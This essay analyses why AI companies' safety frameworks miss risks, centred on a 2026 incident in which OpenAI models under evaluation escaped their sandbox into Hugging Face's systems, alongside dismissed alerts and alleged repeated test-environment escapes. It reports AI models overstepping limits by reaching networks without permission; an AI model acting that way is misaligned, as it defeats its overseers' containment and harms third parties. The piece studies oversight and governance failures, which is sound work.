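A company that promises to pause at a particular threshold may have to pause while its rivals continue. Stelling and colleagues note that California could also fine it up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer vague phrases such as "as appropriate", even if its engineers know exactly what could go wrong.

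The vague wording fits this explanation well. Most of the twelve companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Companies also left out management practices that are easy to copy. A company that adopted the best of its peers' risk governance practices would have scored 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for these omissions, because appointing a risk officer requires money and giving up some freedom, but no scientific breakthrough.

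Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that vague wording may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. One way to tell whether uncertainty or cost is the motive is to watch how the wording changes. Companies motivated by uncertainty would probably make firmer promises as they learn more, while those motivated by cost would probably soften their promises as their models approach a threshold. xAI removed its specific thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded some of them, which looks more like a response to cost.

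Incentives better explain why a company makes no public commitment about a risk than why nobody there thought of it, because employees may discuss a danger every week that their company never mentions in public. A regulator could check which happened by asking employees to list dangers anonymously and comparing their lists with the published framework. If many lists include a risk that the framework omits, scope or incentives probably kept it out. If no list includes it, skill or structure is the more likely explanation.

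### Skill and time

Frameworks that share an organizing scheme differ widely in quality, which suggests that the scheme is not what matters most. Nearly all of the twelve frameworks group risks by hazard, yet their scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Meta's, which is organized by scenario, scored 21%, and the other eleven averaged 19%, a difference much smaller than the 26-point spread among those eleven.

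This is decent evidence that something other than the scheme determines a framework's overall quality. It is weaker evidence about systematic neglect, which concerns the types of risk people miss rather than the number. The sample also includes only one scenario-based framework, and the scores measure written commitments, not hazards found.

Skill is a weaker explanation for what companies missed. All twelve did badly on finding unknown risks, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest overall scores. Amazon and G42 came closest to a real commitment, despite lower overall scores. Carmakers have a standard procedure for finding unknown risks that AI companies could at least have tried to adapt, even if nobody knows how to search for such risks in AI.

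Differences in skill also don't easily explain the results of the hospital teams that analyzed the same use of antibiotics. If one team had been more skilled, its list should have contained most of the failures on the other's, but each team found many that the other missed. Who does the analysis clearly matters a great deal, but the difference seems to come from what people happened to know or think of rather than how skilled they were.

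### Authors who choose a scheme to suit their worries

Even if documents with different schemes reliably covered different risks, the schemes might not be the cause. Someone worried about biological weapons will naturally list hazards, while someone worried about accidents during training will organize the document by stage of development. Each would cover the risks they already cared about and neglect others, whatever headings they used.

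OpenAI's recent documents fit this pattern, since the concern came before the headings. The company tightened its safeguards during training and testing in August 2026 and didn't publish a document organized by stage until November.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets which headings, so even the small inspection experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of published frameworks. Laws that impose headings are a rough substitute for experiments. OpenAI restored a heading for manipulation because of the EU's Code of Practice but did not set any risk tiers under it, so regulators can evidently impose a heading more easily than the analysis it should contain.

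### Which heading covered the evaluation?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation got out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Several passages in OpenAI's two frameworks could have led someone to treat the evaluation itself as a source of harm. Two of these passages mention a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running a model's code.

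| Passage | What it covers | Why a reader might not apply it to an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity | Models that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring | Safeguards against misalignment are for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Preparedness Framework, measuring capabilities | Tests for dangerous abilities | It treats tests as a way to learn about danger |
| Preparedness Framework, further development | Dangers before release | It requires extra safeguards only for models at or approaching the Critical level |
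| Frontier Governance Framework, loss of control | Models that evade their developer's controls | The framework covers internal models only "in some cases" |
| Frontier Governance Framework, insider threats | Sandboxes with restricted outside connections | The heading suggests danger from employees and contractors |

In the passage on measuring capabilities, OpenAI has its evaluators use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This makes sense, because a model that refused dangerous tasks would look less able than it is. But the model under test then has fewer restraints than the one customers use, so the test increases the danger it is meant to measure. The passage's heading doesn't prompt anyone to ask what the model might do during the test.

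The structural explanation has real support here. The framework had a heading for the hazard, but most of the obligations began at deployment or at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High but not Critical. A document organized by stage might have closed this gap, but not necessarily. The ISO/IEC life cycle, for example, has a verification and validation stage, but that stage is meant to check whether a system passes its tests.

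Scope explains some of the same facts. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the break-in was far below that. Lawmakers had left similar gaps. California makes large developers report critical safety incidents, but KQED notes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's reporting duties begin only when a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage never had. California, the EU and OpenAI organized their rules differently, yet all of them paid less attention to testing than to use. They may all have assumed that testing reveals dangers without creating them.

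Someone had evidently thought of the danger, because OpenAI ran the evaluation in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated that sandbox. In a joint letter with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was secure. They disagree about how carefully OpenAI guarded against a known danger, and a new heading in the safety framework would not settle that.

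OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave an explanation closer to a lack of skill or foresight. He said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use, which it considered the riskiest work. Computing demands may also have mattered, since the monitoring OpenAI has now introduced adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

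### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The information explanation is that someone noticed the risk in time, but the people who could have acted didn't know about it. OpenAI's account of the incident gives this explanation considerable support. In late May, an internal team saw models under test reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders handling a related security problem did not know how significant that finding was. OpenAI now lists weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the causes.

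Another warning did reach people who could act, but they gave it too little weight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. They might have decided differently if they had known about the observations in May.

To prevent harm, a company has to notice a risk, tell the right people and get them to act. The chance of managing all three is

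P(prevented) = P(noticed) × P(told, if noticed) × P(acted, if told).

Suppose these chances are 90%, 30% and 80%, so the company prevents the harm 22% of the time. Perfect headings that raised the first chance to 100% would increase this only to 24%, while doubling the chance that the right people hear about the risk would increase it to 43%. The figures are invented, but in a company where employees have already seen the problem, better headings for *finding* risks can't help much.

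Headings might still help with the second step by making it clear who should hear about a problem. The nurse's concern about the triage tool, for example, went nowhere because no heading covered it. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, so these things were presumably less clear before. Finding out whether its framework's headings contributed would require comparing warnings that fit a heading with equally serious ones that didn't. If those that fit usually got further, structure and information would both be part of the explanation.

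Outsiders can't make that comparison without OpenAI's records. Most of what they know about the warnings comes from the company, which has legal reasons to choose its words carefully. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but they studied the models' alignment, not the company's management.

### OpenAI's response

On August 18, OpenAI promised to go beyond its current framework and cover training as well as deployment, and said it would involve outside organizations. It also began requiring monitoring for all training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described these measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

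The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was behind the framework, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

When OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, it said it would review and potentially update it at least once a year. No revision seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has published parts of what one might contain. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this requirement. OpenAI's November document, organized by stage, includes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before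 release.

The delay makes a second incident more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's monitors detected a research model gaining limited internet access in September. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In June, by contrast, staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

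The Preparedness Framework had the same headings both times, but the monitoring and the rules for responding to it had changed, as the information explanation would predict. However, this is a single comparison, and people who had just been through the July incident would have been alert under any framework. By then, OpenAI had also rated a model Critical, which triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards during development.

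### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, people can nearly always name a heading that would have covered it. For July's incident, "harm during evaluation" fits. If the models had instead damaged OpenAI's training data, critics would have asked why there was no heading for that.

Some invented figures show how weak this sort of evidence is. Suppose a determined reviewer can find a suitable missing heading after 95% of the accidents that a document's structure caused, and after 90% of those it didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that structure was to blame should then raise it only to

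0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

Hindsight also makes the information explanation look stronger than it is, because investigators who search through months of records will usually find that somebody noticed something. Suppose a company gets 500 security alerts a year and only one precedes a serious break-in. Staff who dismiss every alert will be right 499 times, but investigators will focus on the one they got wrong. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary of the report says they "should" have.

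Harmless incidents can make this judgment harder. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. If many of these happened before July without consequences, staff may have come to expect the next one to be harmless too. The Nimrod's engineers felt similarly secure because the aircraft had flown for 30 years.

Criticism published before an accident is better evidence than criticism published afterward, because the critics couldn't have tailored it to what happened. In 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the framework's security controls were broad principles that outsiders would find hard to evaluate, and asked for external audits or test results. That supports the incentives explanation, since a company can write vague principles however it organizes its framework. The post also criticized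 the framework's structure because only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. This was fair but did not predict July's gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached the High level in cybersecurity. The difficulty in July was whether an evaluation counted as deployment.

Anyone who thinks headings matter could make a similar prediction about OpenAI's new stages, for example that the safety reviews will catch a research model that tries to reach the internet but miss a flaw the model writes into code that employees use months later. They should publish the prediction now, along with some risks they expect the stages to catch, and see whether the next incidents fit.
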